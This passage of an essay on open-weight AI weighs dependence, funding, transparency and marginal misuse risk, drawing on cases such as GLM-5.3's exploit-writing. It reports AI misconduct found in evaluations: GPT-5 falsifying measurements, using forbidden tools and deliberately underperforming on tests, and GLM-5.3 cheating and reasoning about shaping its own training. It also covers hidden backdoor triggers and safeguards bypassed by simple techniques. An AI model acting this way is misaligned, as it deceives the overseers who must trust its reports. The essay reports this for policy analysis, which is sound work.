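Governments face the same choice. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of these are language models. According to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter by one of the index's authors, developers disclose how they built 40 of the 50. Seventeen started from scratch, 19 used an existing open-weight model and 4 did both. More than half of the 40 therefore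 relied on weights that somebody else had published.

Open-weight models increasingly come from China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable ones do. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that if Europe adopts them uncritically, it will just replace one dependency with another. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares Chinese models to the telecoms equipment Huawei sold around the world. In her account, Chinese companies give the weights away, sell the products around them and profit from the dependence that follows.

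The two dependencies are not equally bad, though. A Chinese developer can refuse to publish its next model, but, unlike Anthropic in June, it can't cut anyone off from one it has already published. The comparison with Huawei works best for a country that also buys Chinese cloud services and chips. A ministry that runs Qwen on its own servers and keeps its data in a standard format could switch to another open model after some testing and retraining.

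### Does cheaper access spread power?

People who fear a concentration of power usually worry about both control over existing models and the ability to make better ones. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over that model, because it can't take the weights back.

Only developers who can pay for the training can still make better models. So far most of the money has gone to closed developers, and investors seem to expect this to continue. *AI Premium*, a 2026 working paper from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, measured how closely companies' share prices moved with growth in the use of AI. Companies with a closer link later earned higher returns. Buying their shares and betting against the companies with the weakest link would have earned about 0.64% a week. This premium was large for links to paid and closed-model use, but absent for open-weight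 use.

This is weak evidence against open models, because shareholders' returns measure profit. If competition between hosts drives the price of an open model down to the cost of running it, the benefit goes to users rather than shareholders. Lower profits for AI companies might even be a sign that power is spreading. Björkegren found some indication that shares in large American technology companies did worse around open releases, but the estimates were too imprecise to rely on.

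Open weights may also shift power to other parts of the industry instead of spreading it. Even with hundreds of free models available, developers would still buy most of their advanced chips from Nvidia and rent much of their computing from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open models would also favour American developers of closed models and give other countries the lead in open ones.

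### Who pays for the next model?

A company that spends a fortune training a model and then gives it away needs some other way to recover the money. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face to analyze how open a developer makes its model and which model other companies then build on. They estimated that the short-term benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs, so a developer that publishes its model must be counting on later benefits, such as a large group of users who are used to its technology.

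Some motives for paying are strategic. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists prestige, influence abroad and the chance to undermine the revenue of American closed developers. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) adds that openness helps China make up for its shortage of computing power. Government money also helps, though often indirectly. Chinese state support goes mainly to chips and basic software, according to MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, but Lawfare reports that Chinese cities compete to reward AI companies, with Beijing offering vouchers for computing power. In the United States, Nvidia helped Reflection raise $2 billion, according to State of AI.

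Kotasthane and colleagues also give distillation as one reason Chinese models are cheap to train. This raises a serious objection. If open developers train their models on the outputs of closed models, somebody still has to pay to develop the closed models, and cheap copies reduce the return on that investment. Widespread use of open models could then slow the progress those models depend on.

The July letter, in the copy on Microsoft's website, places distillation in a long tradition of building on existing technology. That is a fair but partial reply, since closed developers also learned a great deal from published research. A better reply is that the harm has not yet appeared in revenue. Closed models took about 96% of the money on OpenRouter in 2025, although every customer could choose cheap open alternatives. The harm could still appear later, especially if buyers become less reluctant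 to switch. Kotasthane and colleagues credit both distillation and efficient model designs for the low training costs, and nobody outside the companies knows how much each contributes. If distillation accounts for most of the savings, open developers would struggle to stay close to the frontier once closed ones learned to block it.

### A supply that can stop

Companies that publish weights for strategic reasons can stop when their strategy changes. Meta was the leading Western supporter of open weights until April 2026, when it kept its new model, Muse Spark, closed. In August it partly returned to open weights by releasing Muse Glimmer under an Apache 2.0 licence, which is much more permissive than the Llama licences. However, Muse Glimmer has less than a tenth as many weights as the largest Llama 3.1 model.

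Alibaba had already divided its models in a similar way. In 2025 it published many smaller Qwen models but kept its flagships, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, closed. Both companies now give away models that attract users and keep a more valuable one to sell. If other developers do the same, open models will remain plentiful, but the best of them will fall further behind the best closed models.

Governments can also cut off the supply of open models. In July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, including a possible ban on publishing them (CNAS, 2026). Beijing then proposed export controls in October. CNAS saw the controls as a potential shift away from China's long support for open weights, and its paper *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* examines what this would mean for other countries. The 23 national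 projects that had used open-weight models would keep the models they have, but a government that planned to rebuild its national model on each new Qwen release would need another plan.

New suppliers may fill the gap. Moonshot published K3 in the same month as the ministry's meeting, and both Nvidia and Reflection are spending heavily on open models. Customers can therefore expect some open models to be available, but they would be unwise to rely on any particular company to supply them.

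### What public money could change

A standard economic argument for public funding is that a free model benefits many people who never pay its developer, so private companies will tend to publish less than would be best for everyone. If buyers captured a tenth of the savings that Nagle and Yue estimated, they would gain about $2.5 billion a year, which is more than Reflection raised. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

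A publicly funded model could be useful even if it were some way behind the frontier. Demand for translation and other simple work suggests that it would find users, and it would give them a fallback if Meta or Alibaba stopped publishing models. Funders could also insist on more openness than companies usually offer. Apertus, for example, released in September 2025 by Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre, has open training data and code as well as open weights.

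Public funding would help less with chips, since a government laboratory has to buy or rent the same ones as everyone else. It would also do little for programmers and others who pay for the most capable model available, unless governments spent as much as the leading companies. Public support can be as unreliable as a company's, because a new government may cut the budget or restrict the next model to its own citizens. Several governments could reduce that risk by funding one model together under a contract that commits them to publishing each version. Seventeen of the projects in the CNAS index are already training national models from scratch, mostly on their own.

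## Do published weights make AI more transparent?

People who want a transparent AI model may want to know how it works inside, how its developer made it, or how people use it. Published weights let outsiders study how a model works. They reveal little about how the developer made it, because they are only numbers, with no record of which books or decisions shaped them. Publishing them also makes it harder for the developer to observe how people use the model, since copies run on other people's machines.

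### Four questions an outsider might ask

| Question | What the weights allow | What else an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model contain a hidden behaviour? | Unlimited testing, and a look at the model's internal activity | Training data and earlier snapshots, to find out where a behaviour came from |
| Was a particular text in the training data? | An educated guess | The data itself |
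| Do the developer's test scores hold up? | Repeating the test on exactly the model that the developer released | The developer's prompts and test code, and the training data to check for leaked answers |
| Who misuses the model? | Nothing | Usage records from whoever runs it |

Suppose somebody has tampered with a model's training so that the model writes insecure code whenever a request contains a certain three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such phrases, and a tester who tried a thousand a second would need about 4,000 years to try them all. A customer of a closed model can do little except guess. Someone with the weights can also examine the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer, and might notice something odd. This is a real advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find the problem, because nobody has a method for turning a large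 model's weights into a complete list of what it will do.

A novelist might suspect that a company copied her book to train its model. With access to the weights, an expert can calculate the probability the model assigns to each word of a chapter. If the model predicts the chapter almost perfectly, it was probably trained on the text, though perhaps only on long quotations from a fan site. If it predicts the chapter badly, it may still have been trained on the book once and retained little. With access to the training data, the novelist could search for her book directly. Companies have a motive to prevent that. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) suggests that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their data, and notes that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

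Weights are more useful for checking test scores. A developer can change a hosted model without telling anyone, whereas a downloaded copy stays the same. But a model may score well because the test questions were in its training data, and none of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues assessed adequately discloses the extent of this overlap. Scores can also mislead when a model cheats. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular. A tester who recorded only GLM-5.3's final answers would have counted the cheating as success.

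Finding out who misuses a model requires looking at the requests sent to it. Anthropic can search Fable's traffic for signs of an attack. Moonshot can do the same for customers of its own service, but not for people who run K3 through another host or on their own chips. This is hard to fix without losing privacy, one of the main attractions of open weights. A hospital that runs a model in-house to protect its patients' records relies on the same privacy that would hide a criminal. The public can't see misuse of closed models either, unless the developer chooses to report it.

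### What the weights show, and where they stop

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, made a more unsettling discovery in the transcripts of routine tests on GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned, without being prompted, about how its own actions might affect its later training. For example, it considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely.

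In the examples outsiders found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could reason the same way and behave well during training to keep them. Outsiders could spot GLM-5.3's behavior because anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning. The developer of a closed model can hide the reasoning or show only a summary.

Explaining the behaviour was harder. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that it grew out of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. They argue that researchers need to study such reasoning throughout training, and the finished weights don't contain that history.

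James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), makes a broader version of this complaint. In HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he calls the publication of weights alone "open distribution", because people can run the model but can't see how the developer built it. He says this prevents researchers from studying how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions, auditing how fairly it represents different populations, and testing new designs at the scale where new behaviour appears.

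Landay is right about the cultural assumptions, since nobody can trace them to data they haven't seen. Auditors can partly assess fairness by comparing the model's answers about different groups. Testing new designs at full scale depends at least as much on chips as on published information, and few universities could afford the chips even if Moonshot published everything it knew. Landay wants universities to build leading models themselves, which would also bring money to institutions like his.

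The Open Source Initiative says a model's weights give some insight into why it produced a particular answer, but not enough for a full investigation.

### A model with its history attached

Ai2's *Olmo 3*, an announcement from November 2025, describes fully open models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. It reports that users can trace the models' behaviour back to the data and decisions behind it, using the published training data, code and snapshots.

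Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used this material to find a source of a safety problem in Olmo 3. The problem arose in preference training, a late stage in which a developer shows the model pairs of answers and trains it towards the better one. This stage had made the model more capable, but also more willing to help with harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. Because Ai2 publishes the individual pairs, Goodfire could trace part of the change to those in which the "better" answer went along with a harmful request and the "worse" one discouraged it. Goodfire could then alter the data and measure the effect against Ai2's own snapshots.

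They also developed a way to predict, before a full training run, which behaviours a set of pairs would strengthen. They predicted, correctly, that preference training would make Olmo more willing to write stories about characters who relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. No tester would have thought to look for this, which is the difficulty with hidden behaviours. The account comes from Ai2, which wants to show its model in a good light. Still, nobody could repeat the experiment on a model whose developer had published only the weights.

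Snapshots are also useful for basic science. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 42 snapshots of Olmo 3, from before the first training step to the finished model. With only the final weights, researchers could not trace how the model changed during training.

Repeating the training is expensive even when every component is public. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that Ai2 trained the 32-billion-weight model at 1,960 tokens per second on each chip. At that speed, one trillion tokens would take a single chip about 16 years, or a thousand chips about six days. Most researchers will therefore start from a snapshot or use a smaller model.

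Ai2 released five such models in November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* says that training the smallest takes about a day on one server with eight chips, and that the suite includes 1,707 snapshots. The largest has 2.7 billion weights, about a thousandth as many as K3. A trend fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest model's average test score to within 0.3 points, so researchers can learn something about larger models from small ones. But that prediction covered only a doubling in size, so it doesn't show that the trend would hold for a model a thousand times bigger.

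Full openness is also rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it had no reason to understate the openness of these releases.

### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, is the best available comparison of open and closed developers. ("Foundation model" is their term for a large model that people can adapt to many uses.) The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, and publishing the weights earns one of those points. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and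 release, and 36 cover its use and the developer's policies.

For the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents, with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

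| Flagship model | Scores out of 100 | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 50 | 32 |
| Closed | Writer 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 35 | 37 |

Open developers averaged 15 points higher than closed ones, almost entirely because of IBM and AI21 Labs. The median open developer scored lower than the median closed one. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models were by far the most influential of the five open developers', all finished in the bottom half. With only 13 companies, neither gap is strong evidence of a general rule.

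A company's customers seem to affect its transparency more than its release policy does. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the top three places, and all three sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on a model's risks when they build it into their products. Writer keeps its flagship model closed, yet it disclosed the computing power, energy and water used for training, and a total cost of $7 million to $8 million. Only IBM published code that outsiders could use to train and run its model.

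Companies disclosed particularly little about the use of their models. None gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. DeepSeek's only points in this part of the index came from its policies on acceptable use and model behaviour. Anthropic scored higher, and it has published an analysis of one million consumer conversations. A developer can produce such an analysis only if people use the model on its servers.

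The index measures only whether a company discloses something, so a false statement could earn the same point as a true one. It also gives a change log as much weight as a description of the training data detailed enough to replicate the data. The scores describe models from the first half of 2025, so they don't cover K3 or Fable.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall occurred because the 2025 edition replaced or rewrote 91 of the 100 indicators and made several stricter. But part of it occurred because companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing the energy it used for training, and the share of contacted companies willing to submit a report dropped from 74% to 30%.

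### How transparent can a closed model be?

The main public record of a closed model is usually its system card, a report in which the developer describes the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Only four of the 13 companies in the index tested their models for risks before release and published the results at launch. Two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, are closed developers, and the others are IBM and AI21 Labs. None of the three best-known open developers is among the four. The public can therefore learn things from a closed model's system card that it doesn't learn about many open models, at least until somebody else runs the tests.

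However, the developer decides what goes into a system card, and readers usually can't repeat the tests. Only IBM published the code and prompts for its risk tests. System cards are also hard to compare. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns them into trading cards so that people can look for gaps in the reporting, but a common format would make this unnecessary.

Outside audits give readers more reason to trust a system card. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes tests that Apollo ran on GPT-5 before its release in 2025. The model sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid regulatory violations, broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and deliberately did badly on tests so that nobody would remove its abilities. It did these things less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. Apollo published these unflattering results, which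 suggests that audits can be more than advertising. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba did not disclose which outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks.

Structured access could reveal more than published weights. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside AI companies, where they could search a model's training records for the kind of reasoning that Højmark and Newman found in GLM-5.3. An evaluator with those records would know more about a closed model's history than anyone can learn from GLM-5.3's weights. But everyone else would have to trust the evaluator. The developer also decides who gets in, and only Amazon and IBM disclosed how many outsiders had special access to their models.

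### Requiring disclosure without requiring openness

A developer can be fairly transparent without publishing weights, as Writer's 72 points on the index show, while DeepSeek publishes weights and scored only 32. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it. This is a good argument for requiring disclosure by law, since a company's priorities can change from year to year.

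Such duties can apply to every developer. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not they publish the weights. Lawmakers could also require them to measure the overlap between their training data and the tests, or to publish the prompts they used to get their scores.

Companies will object that disclosure helps competitors and thieves. The concern about trade secrets is partly justified for the most advanced models. IBM's model cost only about $10 million to build, and Wan and colleagues found that the developers thought to use the most computing power were also the most secretive about it. Security is a weaker justification for secrecy in general. Anthropic and Google have both cited it as a reason to withhold other information, yet they disclosed how they protect their weights from theft.

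Disclosure duties can't fully replace published weights, because developers only have to disclose what lawmakers thought to ask for. A researcher who has the weights can investigate a new suspicion without asking the developer, who might refuse a critic or close the critic's account. To allow the same for closed models, a law would have to give independent researchers a right of access that the developer couldn't veto.

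Misuse needs a different rule, because the developer of an open model often has no records to disclose. A duty to report serious misuse would also have to cover the companies that host such models, and it would still miss anyone who runs a copy privately.

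## How much danger does publishing the weights add?

Criminals broke into computers long before anyone published a language model, and people could already look up dangerous biology on the internet. Publishing a model's weights does harm only if it makes attacks easier, more frequent or more destructive than they would otherwise be. Researchers call this added danger the marginal risk of a release.

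*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out a method for estimating the danger added by publishing the weights. Its 25 co-authors included academics as well as staff of Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, which all had an interest in open release. They reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and judged the risk analysis in six of them incomplete. Those studies might still have been right, but on their own they did not show that open models had made the world more dangerous.

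### Six steps and a web browser

When programmers repair a security flaw in the Firefox browser, the repair appears in Firefox's public code before users receive the update. An attacker can study the repair to work out the flaw, then attack people who still have the old version. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 used this method on six Firefox releases. It produced working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, for roughly $1,000 each, and they required only one click from the victim.

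Applied to this case, the six steps are:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here it is a criminal gang with some money but nobody who can write an exploit. An intelligence agency already employs such people, so it needs a separate analysis.
2. Describe the existing risk. Skilled attackers were studying repairs by hand before language models existed, and a gang could hire one or buy an exploit.
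3. Describe the existing defences. Firefox updates itself, browsers try to isolate web pages from the rest of the computer, and many companies watch their networks for intruders.
4. Estimate what the open model adds. The gang can now get an exploit for about $1,000 without a specialist, and without an account that a developer could close.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond. Firefox's programmers could ship updates sooner, or keep a repair out of the public code until the update is ready.
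6. State the assumptions. This analysis assumes that the gang can operate the model competently, and that it could not already buy an equally good exploit for less.

The fourth and fifth steps can pull in opposite directions, as some simple arithmetic shows:

expected damage = attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage per success

Suppose gangs launch 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If a new open model lets them launch 1,500 attacks and 3% succeed, the damage rises to $45 million, so the marginal risk of the release is $25 million a year. But if defenders use the same model to find and repair flaws, and the success rate falls to 1%, the damage is only $15 million, less than before the release. These numbers are invented. Real estimates are hard because nobody knows most of the actual values, especially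 the success rate after defenders respond.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues considered a similar example, the automated search for software flaws, and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. Hackers already had free tools for the job, and defenders could use AI too. However, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Lee's experiment is a reason to recheck the second assumption.

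The method doesn't always favour openness. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they found a considerable marginal risk. Anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, many of these models ran on a phone, and there were already victims.

### When small risks add up

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contains the main objection to marginal risk analysis. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, but the increases add up. If each of 15 successive releases raised the number of successful attacks by 5%, nobody would have a strong reason to object to any one of them, but together they would double the number.

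OpenAI's release of gpt-oss shows how this could happen. Before publishing the model, OpenAI asked, among other things, whether it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level on most tests. This check is sensible, but the next developer can compare its model with gpt-oss, and the developer after that can use the newer model for comparison.

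One reply is to measure risk from a fixed point as well as from the latest model. OpenAI partly did this when it also tested whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to "High" capability. In biology, that threshold refers to the help a model gives novices beyond the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline shows how much risk has accumulated, but it doesn't settle what a single developer should do, because withholding a sixth model protects almost nobody if five equally dangerous ones are already online.

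Defences can accumulate as well. Attackers can't use a software flaw once it has been repaired everywhere, so 15 releases need not mean twice as many attacks. This reply is convincing only where repairs keep up with discoveries. Benefits also add up, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be used to weigh them against the risks.

The objection is therefore stronger against a general rule than against an individual release, because a government that permits every model with a small marginal risk has not decided how much total risk it will accept. The danger may also rise unevenly. If an attack needs ten difficult steps and existing models help with nine, a model that helps with the tenth could add far more danger than people would expect from its test scores.

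### Two biology studies from 2025

To estimate what a well-equipped attacker could do with gpt-oss, OpenAI researchers trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then tested it (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). This was more realistic than testing the model as published, since people who download a model can remove its safeguards and add to its skills.

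The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High threshold in both fields. It might have slightly increased what open-weight models could do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study was careful, and more open developers should run studies like it. But it measured how a model performs on tests, which is only indirect evidence of what a person could do with it. It also measured only what OpenAI could get out of gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, and developers have since learned to get much more from further training. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai built that model on the same base model as its predecessor, yet it scored more than twice as high on tests of exploiting flaws. Someone with enough chips could apply newer training methods to old weights, so a worst-case estimate can go out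 of date. Gpt-oss is also small by current standards, since K3 has more than 20 times as many weights.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested people instead. It randomly assigned 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little experience of biology, to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Of these, 128 attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Only four of the 76 people in the internet-only group reported using AI to help them study, and excluding them did not change any of the conclusions.

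The models made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of tasks. About 5% of those with a model succeeded, compared with about 7% of those without. This is some of the best available evidence that laboratory work takes more than knowing what to do, and that having a chatbot doesn't make a novice competent at it.

The trial is weaker evidence that the models were useless, because only nine people in total completed the core tasks, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks and estimated that a model made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models might have slightly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

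The trial also provides little evidence about people with laboratory training, who may pose a greater danger because they lack only particular pieces of knowledge. The models it tested are now well over a year old. Repeating it with K3 or GLM-5.3 and including some trained participants would be expensive but would answer a much more useful question. Current open models do not seem to have stronger safeguards to offset their greater ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

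### What GLM-5.3 can do

The evidence on hacking is newer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the model card, Z.ai writes that this ability "developed faster than we expected". Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that, on Z.ai's own tests, the model came close to Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was further behind at turning them into attacks.

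Outsiders then tested GLM-5.3. CAISI published an assessment on 17 September, and Anthropic published its own, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), on 29 September. Blanco's Spanish-language article *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the number of exploits from Anthropic's test. Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute reported their results in October. The institute's findings appear in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

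| Tester | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Hacking ability overall | The most capable open-weight model |
| Anthropic | Building complete exploits | 50 successes in 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic | Strength of the safeguards | Simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time |
| Irregular | 13 attacks with several stages on simulated networks | Completed three at least once and refused none |
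| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Writing exploits | More than twice as capable as the previous model |

Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to a few organisations in April. If both models had 410 attempts, the difference between 50 and 56 successes could easily be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but testers who don't sell models also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable for an open model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

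Some of the results probably overstate GLM-5.3's ability. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Pogorelec reports that in about 80% of the successful runs that the company examined, the model relied partly on code it had reconstructed from memory. A model that remembers the original program can look for the planted flaw by comparing the two versions. This helps much less with a real flaw, because the original program already contains it.

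Simulated networks are also easier to attack than most real ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company with about 20 computers. An attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for roughly 20 hours. K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, and the best closed models in six or seven. But the range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure that there was a way through. The attacker also starts with a foothold inside the network. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself. That is less worrying for a bank, but many businesses are small and weakly defended.

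### Added risk compared with what?

GLM-5.3's marginal risk depends on what the attacker could have used instead. A government with its own skilled hackers gained little from the release. An attacker with access to Mythos Preview would also have gained little, but Anthropic had limited that model to trusted defenders. For most criminals, the realistic alternatives were a closed model with safeguards or an older open one.

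Neither the safeguarded Claude models nor K3 was as useful for attacking people as GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work against safeguarded Claude models. K3, published a month before GLM-5.3, did not produce the most serious type of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks that UK AISI and CAISI set it. The most capable models did so in 20 on average. So Anthropic seems right that GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious people can do, even though better models already existed.

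Running GLM-5.3 does not cost much. It has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At one byte each, the weights would fit on an eight-chip server of the type that rents for about $24 an hour.

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that tests of individual skills can miss part of the danger. Criminal groups have to break in, stay hidden, spread through the network and get paid, and he thinks most of them are not held up by any one difficult task. A private AI agent could help at several of these stages. If he is right, a model could be very useful to criminals without being the best at writing exploits. His argument was about GLM-5.2, before the improvements that worried Anthropic.

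### No public attacks, so far

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build Ai2's open models, replied on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai published its weights. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

Hearing of no such attack weakens the case more if the public would have been likely to hear of one. Suppose someone had put the chance of criminals using GLM-5.3 in a serious attack by early October at 50%. Hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 17% if investigators could publicly trace four out of five such attacks within that time, but only to about 44% if they could trace one in five.

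The lower figure for tracing seems more realistic. Victims often take months to discover a break-in, and some never announce it. Investigators can't always tell from an exploit which model wrote it. Z.ai also can't see what people do with private copies, so the same amount of misuse would leave much less public evidence with an open model than with a closed one.

The lack of reports is still strong evidence against the prediction that publishing such a model would immediately cause a wave of crippling attacks, because people would have noticed hospitals and power companies shutting down even if nobody knew which model the attackers had used. It is much weaker evidence against a gradual rise in fraud and extortion.

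Later that month, Lambert (2026) reopened the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* It describes "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical flaws, including in the software-development platform GitLab. People saw these disclosures as the moment when AI's risks to cybersecurity began to materialise. The Wall Street Journal reported that emergency response teams were under strain. Lambert wrote that this "seems like the system working", because more people were trying to repair the internet.

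These disclosures are poor evidence about GLM-5.3 in either direction. A disclosure means that somebody found a flaw, possibly before any criminal did, and closed models find flaws too. Still, Lee's experiment suggests that even a successful repair effort carries risk. Each published repair can show attackers where to look, so a month with hundreds of repairs gives them hundreds of chances to strike before users update. Whether Black October made people safer depends largely on how quickly they installed the updates.

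Better evidence would come from the investigation of actual break-ins. Investigators sometimes seize an attacker's servers, and could report which models they find there.

### When the defender gets refused

Open weights can also be useful to defenders. When Hugging Face had to investigate an intrusion, closed models refused to help, so it used a Chinese open-weight model.

The refusals are hard to avoid because an attacker might ask the same questions as someone investigating a break-in. The investigator has to show the model malicious code and ask what it does, how the intruder moved through the network and what the intruder could have done next. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that searching for flaws with a closed model isn't necessarily misuse, and that developers would struggle to tell legitimate searches from misuse. A stricter filter therefore stops more attackers but also refuses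 more of their victims.

An open model avoids this problem, and it lets the victim keep evidence such as passwords or customers' records on its own machines. Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, it argued that small security teams and developers of open-source software should have access to advanced defensive tools, rather than a few closed developers keeping control of them.

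The incident is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hurt defenders, but not that publishing weights is the only solution. A closed developer could approve security teams in advance, as Anthropic and OpenAI both do for their most capable hacking models. In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, selected organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. But a company dealing with its first break-in may not have applied, and it can't wait a week for approval. An open model of moderate ability might be enough for that company, so the incident is a weak argument for publishing the most dangerous models.

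### Why biology may be different from hacking

Defenders of a computer network can examine their own code and records, which an outside attacker usually can't see. Kapoor and colleagues expected AI to favour defenders because they have this access and AI can quickly analyse a huge number of warning signs. Once a programmer has repaired a flaw, defenders can also distribute the repair to millions of computers at almost no cost.

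Attackers have advantages too. They need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Many devices never receive updates, and hospitals may keep old machines running for years because replacing them is expensive. So a strong open model could help Firefox, which has professional programmers and automatic updates, while increasing the risk to a town council with an old server and no security staff. The overall effect would depend on how many organisations resemble each.

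Defence is much slower in biology. Researchers have to design and test a vaccine, factories have to produce it, and health workers have to give it to people, some of whom will refuse. AI may shorten the design stage, but the rest would still take time. A contagious virus can spread without further work by the person who released it. Amodei's fear about biology is based on this difference in speed.

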